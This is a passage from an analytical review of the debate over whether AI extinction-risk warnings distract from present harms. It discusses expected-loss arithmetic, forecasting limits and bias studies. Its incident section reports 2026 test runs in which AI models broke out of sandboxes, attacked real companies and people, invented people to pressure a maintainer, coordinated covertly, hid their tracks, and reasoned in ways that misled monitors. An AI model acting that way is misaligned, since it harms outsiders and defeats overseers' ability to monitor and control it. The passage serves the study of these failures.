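Their evidence is better support for the claim that the critics have not proved displacement than for the claim that none occurs. The California example shows that one governor could deal with both kinds of bill, but not what legislators would have done with the time they spent on the bill he vetoed. The allegation about OpenAI is also compatible with the critics' view, because a company can silence its employees about specific dangers while its executives talk about extinction in general terms. Risto Uuk, one of the authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause in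 AI development. His affiliation is a reason to check the examples, but it does not make them wrong.

The reconstruction also leaves out a simpler argument from scarcity. Officials have limited time, and warnings about extinction take up time they would otherwise have spent on present harm. This argument does not depend on executives having influence or on investment changing. But officials might otherwise have spent the time on taxes, or the warnings might have persuaded them to spend more time on AI issues of every kind. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis which found that interest in AI ethics had grown or held steady as warnings about extinction spread. That counts against a large displacement, but interest might have grown faster without the warnings.

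The distraction argument, if sound, shows that warnings about extinction take attention away from present harm, not that AI couldn't cause extinction. Whether the warnings are still justified depends on how likely extinction is and what the warnings achieve, so calling existential risk a distraction already assumes that present harm deserves the attention more.

Hanna and Bender defend that assumption partly by denying that language models can reason. They compare the models to Magic 8 Balls, toys that give random answers. Their list of present harms doesn't depend on the comparison.

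### "Big bang, low bar"

The philosopher Huw Price replied directly to *Nature*. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Hospital emergency departments already work this way, accepting many false alarms because missing a heart attack is much worse than examining a healthy patient.

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers warned that cold weather could damage the seals in its booster rockets, but managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while its engineers thought the chance was about 1 in 100. Price suggests that a technology that might kill everyone should be at least about as safe as a commercial flight, where the chance of a serious accident is roughly 1 in 10 million. He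 argues that *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to dismiss the danger with anything like that confidence, especially when leading AI scientists disagreed with them.

Price's argument is a good reply to an editorial that told people to stop talking about doomsday. But a low threshold for taking a danger seriously does not determine how much money or time to spend on it, since pandemics, nuclear war and climate change meet that threshold too. Price also does not answer *Nature*'s complaint about who dominates the discussion, though a danger can be real even if the people who talk about it most profit from the technology.

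*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) responds to the Center for AI Safety's statement with the related objection that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. It argues that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should have shut down their data centres. This argument has some force against executives who sign warnings and keep building. But it is too strict as a general test of urgency, because a danger twenty years away is urgent now if preventing it takes twenty years.

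### The case for putting extinction first

The usual case for giving priority to extinction multiplies the size of a loss by its probability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes this as

E[L] = P(E) × E[L | E]

where P(E) is the probability of the event, E[L | E] is the average loss if it happens, and E[L] is the expected loss. To compare ways of spending money, what matters is how much each would change the expected loss. If a project lowers the probability of extinction by Δp, and 8.2 billion people are alive, then

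expected deaths averted = 8,200,000,000 × Δp

A project that cuts extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points averts 8.2 million expected deaths. One that cuts it by one in a billion averts about eight. If each project costs $1 billion, the first costs about $122 per expected death averted and the second about $122 million.

By the same formula, a project against extinction would prevent more expected deaths than a project certain to save 1,000 lives if it cut the probability of extinction by more than 1,000 divided by 8.2 billion, or about one in 8 million. People who disagree about the exact probability can still ask whether a project would reduce it by that much.

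Whether extinction risk distracts from present harm depends on how large the risk is and how much people can reduce it. In 2022, a forecasting tournament asked AI experts and skilled general forecasters to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the results in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. The table applies the formula to three of those estimates and to a much lower one.

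| Estimated risk of extinction | Deaths averted by removing 1% of the risk | Deaths averted by removing a millionth of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 12% (upper quartile of AI experts) | 9.84 million | 984 |
| 3% (median AI expert) | 2.46 million | 246 |
| 0.38% (median general forecaster) | 311,600 | 31 |
| One in a million | 82 | 0.008 |

If a project can remove 1% of the extinction risk, its expected benefit is large even under the general forecasters' low estimate. If it can remove only a millionth of the risk, many ordinary charities could match its expected benefit, even under the AI experts' much higher estimates. Tractability, meaning how much of the risk the work can remove, therefore matters as much as the probability of extinction.

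Some critics doubt that anyone can do useful work on extinction risk. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) cites the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars when nobody has set foot there. This doubt was reasonable in 2015, when safety researchers had no systems that resembled the ones they feared. They can now test capable models for dangerous abilities, although removing a danger is harder than finding it.

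Others think the problem is easy. Steven Pinker's advice on a malevolent, all-powerful computer is "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues agree that people will have chances to intervene, but they think the chances before anyone builds a superintelligence are much better than the later ones. A machine that was far better than people at planning and persuasion might talk its operators out of switching it off. If so, work on the problem may be more useful now than later, and waiting for clear evidence would mean missing some of the better chances to intervene.

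The calculation so far counts only people alive today, but longtermists also count the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct. If 100 billion people would otherwise live in the future, and each counts as much as a person alive now, a one-in-a-billion cut in the risk saves 108 expected lives instead of eight. With larger future populations, the expected lives saved soon exceed anything that work on present harm could achieve. Counting future people therefore matters most when a project reduces the risk by a tiny amount. A project that cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points looks excellent even if only people alive today count.

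*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that many longtermists consider AI the largest existential risk of this century. If their arguments about AI risk are weak, spending on poverty, global health or climate change becomes more attractive by comparison.

Counting expected deaths also favours a focus on extinction for a reason unrelated to probability. Most of the harms Hanna and Bender list are not deaths, so a wrongful arrest or a stolen wage cannot be counted until someone decides how many of them equal one life. Prunkl and Whittlestone add that some people believe society should help the worst off first. People with that belief would probably work on injustice in AI even if they correctly calculated that extinction had far higher expected deaths.

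### Objections to the probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor object that governments should not use numbers like those in the table at all. They say a forecaster can justify a probability in three ways, none of which works for extinction caused by AI:

- Past cases: insurers estimate the risk of a car crash from records of similar drivers, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened.
- A reliable theory: astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids using physics and thousands of small impacts, but no such theory exists for technology and politics.
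- Personal judgment: this is all that remains, and the judgments vary enormously. In the 2022 tournament, the upper quartile of AI experts was at least 100 times as high as the lower quartile of general forecasters, although the participants had spent months trying to persuade one another.

A forecaster's good record on other questions does not show that their estimates of rare dangers are reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives an answer below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million danger at least 10,000-fold, but such dangers are rare and hardly affect an average score. If ε is the lowest answer the forecaster will give, the number of forecasts needed to detect the habit grows roughly as 1/ε⁴ under one common scoring rule and 1/ε⁶ under another. With ε at 0.01, that is about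 100 million forecasts under the first rule and a trillion under the second.

People who worry about extinction concede part of this. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the dangers of AI, accepts that there is no standard method for calculating the probability of doom. Combining many estimates doesn't necessarily help, because the forecasters may share biases. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports 241 models' answers to a question from a survey of AI researchers. The researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 100%. Agreement among the models would add little evidence, since they learned from much of the same human writing.

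Price replies that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and disputed, but people have to use them anyway because doing nothing is also a choice. Some researchers give ranges to show their uncertainty. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) explains that such a figure describes an assessor's belief given what they know, not how often an event happens. An assessor can honestly give a range of 0.1% to 10%, but a government that multiplies it by the world's population of 8.2 billion gets anywhere from 8.2 million to 820 million expected deaths.

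Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against an argument they compare to Pascal's wager, which holds that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward justifies believing in God. The argument is that if extinction counts as an almost unlimited loss, any probability above zero makes preventing it the top priority. Price answers that the estimates for AI are far from tiny. This is true of the published estimates, but it will not persuade someone who thinks they are guesses.

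Much of this disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor place it on people who want the state to restrict AI, because a democratic government should be able to justify limits on freedom to the people those limits harm. Price places it on people who want to ignore the danger, because a mistake could kill everyone. These positions conflict less than they seem to. Funding research or inspecting powerful models is a small sacrifice compared with extinction, so it requires less evidence. A ban on AI development would be a large sacrifice and requires more. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help across a wide range of risk estimates. They also say that restrictions would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a judgment about probabilities that nobody can check.

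*Humanity in the Age of AI* argues that the evidence already points to a low risk. The paper reasons that in sixty years of research, AI has never rapidly improved itself or schemed strategically against people, so anyone who updates their beliefs properly should become more sceptical. But evidence lowers the probability of a theory only if the theory made that evidence less likely than the alternatives did. Most people who fear superintelligence expect trouble from machines about as capable as people, so they would have predicted quiet decades from 1965 to 2020, just as sceptics would. Those decades therefore barely favour either side. The claim that nothing of the kind has happened is also harder to defend since METR found AI models speeding up AI development at Anthropic.

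### The complaint that ethics advice is too vague

AI ethics has also drawn the complaint that engineers cannot build its recommendations into a system. Some work in the field does stay at the level of principles. In *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Gwagwa and Mollema (2024) want countries to agree on the main benefits and harms of AI and on essential standards, so that rich countries don't impose their values on Africa and other regions. They say that they do not set out concrete policies and that their principles are a starting point for writing them.

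That is a fair limit for a paper about international negotiations, which is not written for programmers. Other recommendations from AI ethics are concrete but apply to organisations. For example, a company can give rejected job applicants a right of appeal without changing any code.

Researchers can also turn a concern about fairness into a measurement. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* recommends looking at records of past harm, measuring a system's errors on a random sample, and reporting how uncertain the result is. Suppose a hiring program wrongly rejects 30 of 100 qualified women and 20 of 100 qualified men. The gap is 10 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of

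1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 100) ≈ 0.12

or 12 points, so the gap could be due to chance. With 1,000 women and 1,000 men and the same rates, the margin falls to about 4 points, and chance becomes a very poor explanation. The company could then set a maximum gap and refuse to use any program that exceeds it.

A company that has measured the gap must still decide how large a gap is acceptable and whether a program should choose employees at all. Those decisions depend on values. AI safety has the same difficulty, because "do what people really want" is no easier to program than "be fair". Swoboda and colleagues illustrate the fear of misaligned AI with the story of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat.

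### Positions that reject the choice

Several researchers deny that anyone has to choose between addressing present harm and preventing extinction. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in *Time*, Brauner and Chan (2023) argued that dealing with AI's current problems could help to prevent extinction. Price also wants people to work on both, partly because decisions made now about technology can limit later choices.

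Swoboda and colleagues use the name "human frailty" for a more sweeping argument, that AI will threaten humanity only if people are careless, greedy or malicious. Because society already has good reasons to guard against those faults, the argument goes, separate work on AI takeover is mostly unnecessary. Swoboda and colleagues reply that "human frailty" covers almost any mistake, so the advice to guard against it is of little use until someone works out which mistakes could be fatal. That may require the same work on takeover scenarios that the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

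Prunkl and Whittlestone think the labels "near-term" and "long-term" create some of the conflict. A community split into two camps can easily neglect the lasting effects of today's systems, such as changes in what people expect to keep private or inequality that becomes hard to reverse. The labels also lead people to misread each other. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Nick Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superintelligence soon, but Bostrom's argument did not require it to be close. Clearer language can prevent that kind of mistake, but funders with limited money would still have to choose between projects.

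Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) connects present harm to extinction more directly. In the usual scenario, which she calls "decisive," a superintelligence escapes control and suddenly causes a catastrophe. In her "accumulative" alternative, many smaller harms gradually weaken society until an event it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

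Her example, set in 2040, is a "perfect storm" of manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and lost trust, economic instability, and rights violations. Convincing fakes have made public debate almost impossible, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, and people who no longer trust their governments or the news riot instead of cooperating. Countries busy with their own crises cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

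The important step is the interaction between problems. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the five has a 1% chance of becoming a crisis in a given year. If they are independent, the chance that all five do so is 0.01⁵, or one in 10 billion. If any one crisis raises the chance of each of the others to 30%, the chance of all five becomes about

5 × 0.01 × 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.0004

or one in 2,500. Someone who studied each problem separately would miss nearly all of the danger. But nobody knows the real numbers, and Kasirzadeh accepts that researchers still need simulations and ways to detect when society is close to a threshold.

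Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites Covid-19 as a local crisis that spread worldwide. The pandemic supports her point about how fast a shock can travel, but not the claim that the damage would be permanent, since economies and supply chains recovered. Her scenario also relies on AI that can attack power grids and help people design pathogens, which AI safety researchers already study as dangers in their own right.

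She recommends central control of the most advanced AI, similar to the control of nuclear weapons, and a network of regulators who watch different parts of society and share what they find. That would bring the two research communities closer together. Some ethics researchers may still dislike the reasoning, because it risks making a wrongful arrest matter for its contribution to a possible collapse, when most wrongful arrests will never contribute to one and are wrong regardless.

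Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, propose a different common ground. They sort opinions by whether people take seriously AI's power to transform society, and whether they take seriously the obstacles that slow its effects, such as regulation, habits and the time organisations need to change. Many AI executives take only the power seriously, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who focus on slowing the technology. Others want to protect existing institutions and make AI fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues take both the power and the obstacles seriously. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will set the pace of change.

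*AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses a program for predicting sepsis to show why they expect delays. The program seemed accurate in development, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Institutions that have had such experiences are slow to trust the next system, however capable it is.

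Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against the dangers of AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) contrasts the idea with most AI safety policy, which tries to find dangerous abilities in a model and change how companies build or release it. Adaptation prepares the rest of society for models that exist anyway. For example, a power company that can run its grid by hand is better protected against an AI-driven attack, an ordinary criminal and a software fault, and it can justify the expense without estimating the probability of extinction.

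Resilience would help most against Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario, which depends on a weakened society. It would help much less against a superintelligence that could anticipate and defeat every defence, so people who think such a system is likely will still want to stop companies from building one. A more robust power grid also doesn't help someone whom the police arrest because of a faulty face match. Kapoor and colleagues identify work that serves both causes, but a government that funds it must still divide the rest of its budget between them.

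## Recorded harms and incidents as evidence

Until 2026, people worried about present harms could cite actual cases, but those worried about losing control of AI relied mainly on argument. Then, in July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute disclosed that AI models had attacked real companies and people during security tests. Both sides can now cite recorded incidents, but the two sets differ greatly in how many people they involve and in what conclusions about the future they can support.

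### Studies of present harm

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. They used 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and sorted them by skin tone. The programs' average error rates ranged from about 6% to 12%, but they misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men and between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

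When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 1.5% and IBM's to 17%. Amazon's program, which the first test had not covered, had a 31% error rate for the same group.

Like programs that guess a person's sex, programs that match faces to identify suspects make more errors for some groups than others. In December 2025 the British government released tests by the National Physical Laboratory of a program that police use to search a national database. At one setting, when the person was not in the database, the program still suggested a match in 0.04% of searches for white people and 5.5% of searches for black people. For black women the figure was 9.9%. The *Washington Post* reported in January 2025 that police in the United States had wrongfully arrested at least eight people after facial recognition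 matches.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The study covered 43,539 white and 6,079 black patients at one hospital. The program predicted how much each patient would cost, as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. But the health system spent less on black patients than on equally ill white patients, so a black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. Among patients whose scores qualified them automatically, black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Removing the bias would have raised the black share of that group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

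This is the clearest of the older cases because the program was in use on real patients and its bias came from a single design choice. Working with the manufacturer, Obermeyer and colleagues changed what the program predicted and cut the bias by 84%.

The problem has since reappeared in another form in language models. In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, Omar and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, changing only the description of the patient. The models recommended mental health assessments for some groups of LGBT patients six to seven times as often as doctors considered necessary, and recommended more scans for patients with high incomes.

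*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) tested language models for racial prejudice without mentioning race. The study gave the models texts in African American English and standard American English, then asked about the writers. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary criminal trials, they convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard American English. When the choice was between life in prison and death, they chose death for 27.7% and 22.8% respectively. Training with human feedback had made the models more polite about black people when race came up openly, but it had not removed the prejudice about dialect. In 2025, Hofmann and a different group of co-authors found a comparable prejudice against speakers of German dialects.

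However, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested leading models on realistic hiring tasks and found that they favoured black over white candidates and women over men, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12%. Studies of older systems gave no basis for predicting the direction of this discrimination.

The harm to data workers comes from making AI rather than using it. In January 2023 *Time* magazine published an investigation of Kenyan workers who labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and self-harm so that OpenAI could train a filter for ChatGPT. Their employer, an outsourcing company called Sama, paid them between about $1.32 and $2 an hour after tax, while its contracts set a rate of $12.50 an hour for the work. All four workers *Time* interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally. Sama disputed some of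 the figures, including how many passages workers had to read in a shift. Four interviews are too few to show how common such injuries are. For a larger inquiry, *Scroll. Click. Suffer.* (2025), the labour rights group Equidem spoke to 113 data labellers and content moderators in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines, and documented more than 60 cases of serious harm to mental health.

Some of these studies tested systems rather than recording harm to actual people. Buolamwini and Gebru measured errors on portraits, and Hofmann and colleagues used hypothetical defendants. Their results show how a system could harm people if a police force or court relied on it. This is still a conditional forecast, but it requires much less extrapolation than any argument about extinction.

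### Models that attacked real systems

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal security test had broken out of a "sandbox", an isolated environment for running risky software, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports that OpenAI's employees did not direct the attack and did not know about it for several days. The models were looking for the answers to their test.

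The news led Anthropic to search its own records. It announced three cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and later found a fourth. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported another in August.

| Who ran or commissioned the test | What the models did | Known effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Left a sandbox and broke into Hugging Face | Reached four accounts |
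| Anthropic (Mythos 5) | Published a malicious software package | 15 systems installed it, and the model entered a security company's database |
| Anthropic (Opus 4.7) | Attacked a real company with a name like that of its fictional target | Downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Anthropic (internal research model) | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped on recognising that they were real | Unauthorised access |
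| Anthropic (early Opus 4.6) | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Unauthorised access |
| UK AISI (Mythos 5) | Submitted malicious code to a real project and invented people to press for its approval | The project's maintainer refused it |

The conditions differed. OpenAI's models had to break out of their sandbox. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but an outside contractor had mistakenly left them connected. AISI had deliberately given its models access. All three organisations had turned off safeguards that normally block hacking, to find out the most the models could do.

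UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one test by seven models. In ten of those runs, models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these came from nine of the model's 43 runs, or 21%. AISI found no resulting harm in the real world, but this was the first time it had seen a model use social engineering against real people.

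The OpenAI case was larger. The AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research investigated it and found, according to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, that about 1,200 agents had coordinated the attack through message boards they had set up for themselves, and had tried to cover it up. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* explains that some of their tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended, so the agents divided up the search for another way to satisfy the test.

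### Whether the models knew

In July, Anthropic described its three cases as closer to operational failures, since Claude had apparently attacked real targets believing they were part of a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September because it relied on the models' written reasoning, which further experiments showed was biased. When Anthropic's researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence without the rest of the task, they were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic now describes two faults: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to keep working on a task even when that could cause harm.

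Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested the same question at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They recreated the July incident in a simulation and stopped it just before the model submitted its malicious code. They then edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding facts which showed that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, even though it usually said an attack would harm a real person when they asked it directly. When they added a section with the words "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

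Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for treating the maintainer as fictional. It cited an instruction file for an AI coding assistant in his project, though many human programmers have such files, and the date being 2026, though that was the correct year. All the clearly invalid reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported carrying on with the task. They call this "motivated reasoning", though they accept that the training methods they suspect of causing it are hard to examine from outside Anthropic.

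In a broader simulation with 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. The rate was 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1% or less for the other four models. The fall among Anthropic's newer models is encouraging but hard to interpret, because those models more often suspected they were being tested. Astra's rate may instead be too high, because in 89% of runs it correctly stated in its reasoning that the results it was receiving were fabricated, and it might have acted differently on the real internet.

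### Failures of care or failures of control

Many critics of the AI companies think the word "rogue" gives the companies an excuse. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that investigators who focus on a model's behaviour rather than management's decisions may end up building the company's defence. Branch (2026) points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* that OpenAI chose the system's capabilities, the test's objectives and which safeguards to leave off, and calls the result "a foreseeable governance failure". Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, argues in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that describing a model as going rogue moves the blame from the experimenters to the experiment. Gebru and Bender objected to talk of a "runaway model" for the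 same reason.

The critics have good evidence. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that two employees had told executives the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly so the models could be released on time. *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites researchers who considered the attack on Hugging Face noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable.

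Anthropic reports that it trained two versions of Mythos 5 and gave one of them tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure when it met a legitimate obstacle. Employees found the version without this training more usable, and Anthropic chose it. The company now considers that decision a mistake that probably made the model less safe.

AISI's incident fits the critics' reading less well, because AISI sells nothing and so had no product to rush out. But its staff also left internet access open, gave some agents a faulty description of the task, and failed to review an old risk judgment as the models improved, so people can evidently be careless with powerful models even without a profit motive.

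*The 'War Games' Problem*, by a law scholar in Homeland Security News Wire, goes further and argues that AI agents do not go rogue at all. It says that software pursuing every available route to its goal is behaving as expected if its makers have not specified the limits. In the experiment by Järviniemi and colleagues, adding an explicit prohibition stopped the attack in 22 of 25 runs, so specifying limits matters. The prohibition failed in the other three, which is a poor result for such a plain rule. However, it appeared in the model's notes, and it might have worked better in the original instructions.

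AI safety researchers tend to say that both the precautions and the models failed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, criticises the companies for leaving their models unsupervised. But he thinks the failure of alignment training (training a model to act as its makers intend) matters most, because a well-aligned model would have stopped and told someone.

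Comparing models in the same situation helps separate the effect of the model from that of the test environment. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that when Anthropic restarted the AISI incident from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. If the test environment were the whole explanation, the models would have behaved alike. But Anthropic also believes its own four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been properly isolated.

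The critics' reading and the safety reading therefore concern different questions. The model's dispositions helped cause the attacks, and people at a company produced those dispositions and decided where the model could run. The company is still responsible if the model is misaligned, just as a carmaker is responsible for faulty brakes. But blaming the company doesn't correct the misalignment, and even a careful company would need to know how to avoid it in training.

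### What incident databases count

Databases of AI incidents seem to offer a way to compare the two kinds of harm. The best known, the AI Incident Database, collects reports, mostly from the news, of AI systems allegedly harming or nearly harming people. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56% more than the year before. The increase could reflect more harm, wider use of AI or more journalists looking for such stories.

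The count also depends on how an incident is defined. AISI's case could be counted as one security incident, ten runs or 19 unauthorised actions. A biased hospital program that misjudges thousands of patients can be a single entry, as can a chatbot that insulted a customer. The number of entries is therefore a poor measure of how many people were harmed.

Incident databases miss harm that nobody notices. Black patients in Obermeyer's study could not have known that white patients with the same illnesses had higher scores, and the researchers found the pattern only because they had both the scores and the medical records. People whom a program rejects for a job or a loan likewise cannot see how it treated similar applicants. Other harm may go unreported because workers have signed agreements not to discuss what they do.

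Loss-of-control incidents can go unrecorded because the companies hold the evidence. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test transcripts but missed a group that contained the fourth incident. A later search of roughly 481 million found nothing else as serious. A model's biased reasoning can also mislead monitoring software. In the malicious package incident, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. When researchers showed the monitor only the actions, it flagged about half.

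Despite these gaps, the difference in scale is clear. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that programs like the one they studied were applied to about 200 million Americans a year. Only some of those people lost care they should have had, but their number is bound to be far larger than the number of known victims of the 2026 attacks, who were mostly organisations and their users. The attacks led to stolen data, deleted records and a great deal of work for security staff, whereas present harms include wrongful arrests, missed treatment and trauma. Someone who wants to reduce the harm AI has demonstrably done so far would start with the ordinary systems.

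### How far the incidents support a forecast

Past harms are a good guide to future ones when the same kind of system stays in use under similar conditions. If a hospital uses cost to measure need and spends less on one group, its program will underestimate that group's need again next year. But these forecasts can go out of date when a company fixes a program, as Microsoft did, or when a new kind of model has different biases.

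The 2026 attacks are much harder to turn into a rate. Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in 21% of its runs at AISI. In Anthropic's first search, the three incidents came from six runs among about 141,000 transcripts, or roughly one in 23,500. Neither figure is a rate for ordinary use, in which safeguards are on and few people ask a model to hack anything. The AISI runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found. Both records support a modest forecast that some capable models will attack outsiders if developers give them hard or impossible tasks with internet access and weak supervision.

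The old objection that AI safety is speculative therefore no longer applies to some of its concerns. A model can escape a test environment, deceive people without being told to, or coordinate with other copies of itself without its makers noticing. AISI says goal-directed deception of this kind was largely theoretical until recently. Warnings about a permanent loss of control are still speculative, in that they go well beyond anything observed.

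According to The Nation, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the OpenAI case, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She feared that later groups of agents would hide their tracks better. Hers is an informed impression of how far the agents got, but it doesn't tell us how likely a takeover is, because the remaining steps could be much harder. To cause extinction, AI systems would have to keep operating after people discovered them, secure their own computing power, defeat a determined response from governments, and then kill everyone. Staff at AISI stopped the agents within about an hour of the alarm. A volunteer stopped the most serious attack just by reading a suspicious piece of code, although AISI admits that the margin was narrow in several cases.

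The incidents do support one part of the argument for extinction risk. Theorists have long held that a system can become dangerous without hating people or even having a goal of its own, because money and access help with almost any task. During its attempt to publish a malicious package, Mythos 5 tried to use other people's payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency in order to finish an exercise. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of its four incidents. This is reassuring about the models' motives, but it doesn't rebut the theorists' prediction that an assigned task would be enough to make a system dangerous.

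How much the incidents should change someone's mind depends on how likely they were under each theory. Suppose a person gave AI catastrophe a 1% chance and thinks attacks like these were five times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that was not. The odds rise from 1:99 to 5:99, or about 4.8%. A sceptic who began at one in a million would reach only five in a million. A critic who expected careless companies to cause such chaos anyway might think the attacks about equally likely in both worlds, and so barely change their estimate.

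Narayanan and Kapoor argued that nobody could estimate the risk of extinction from AI the way astronomers estimate the risk from asteroids, partly because there were no smaller events of the same kind to learn from. Some have now occurred, such as the infection of 15 computers. But astronomers also know how the frequency of impacts falls as asteroids get larger, and nobody has a comparable rule relating small AI incidents to the probability of extinction.

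## What counts of research papers show about the two fields

If the institutional form of the distraction hypothesis is right, then as research on catastrophic risk grows, research on present harm should shrink, or at least grow more slowly than it otherwise would. Several teams have tried to measure the two fields by counting papers. Most used language models to sort thousands of papers, so their results depend heavily on the criteria they gave the models.

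### A forerunner: 100 papers read by hand

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) examined the 100 most cited papers published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read the main non-technical parts of each paper sentence by sentence and noted every quality presented as desirable. Performance came up in 96 papers, the ability to generalise in 89 and efficiency in 84. None mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Sixty-eight papers named no societal need that the work might meet, and 98 did not mention any potential harm.

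All these papers predate the boom in safety research, so competition from work on extinction cannot explain their neglect of present harm. They neglected extinction too. Other researchers imitate these papers, which are the most cited. They are not typical, however, and someone who invents a faster training method may have little to say about society. The share of these papers with at least one company author rose from 24% in 2008–09 to 55% in 2018–19.

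Birhane and colleagues argued that people had to read the papers themselves. They tested keyword searches and simple classifiers, which missed new values and favoured the ones that were easiest to spot. Language models now analyse text far better than those tools did, but many later studies give them less of each paper. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025), for example, looks for values only in abstracts and leaves introductions and full papers to future work. An abstract shows what the authors chose to put first, so it may leave out a discussion of harm, which often comes near the end of a paper.

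### What each study counts as safety

Three larger studies compare AI safety with AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller examined who writes papers with whom, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined how papers in one field treat the other. In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Oduro examined what the papers are about, especially whether they deal with harm to Black people.

| | Roytburg and Miller | Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | Silva and Oduro |
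|---|---|---|---|
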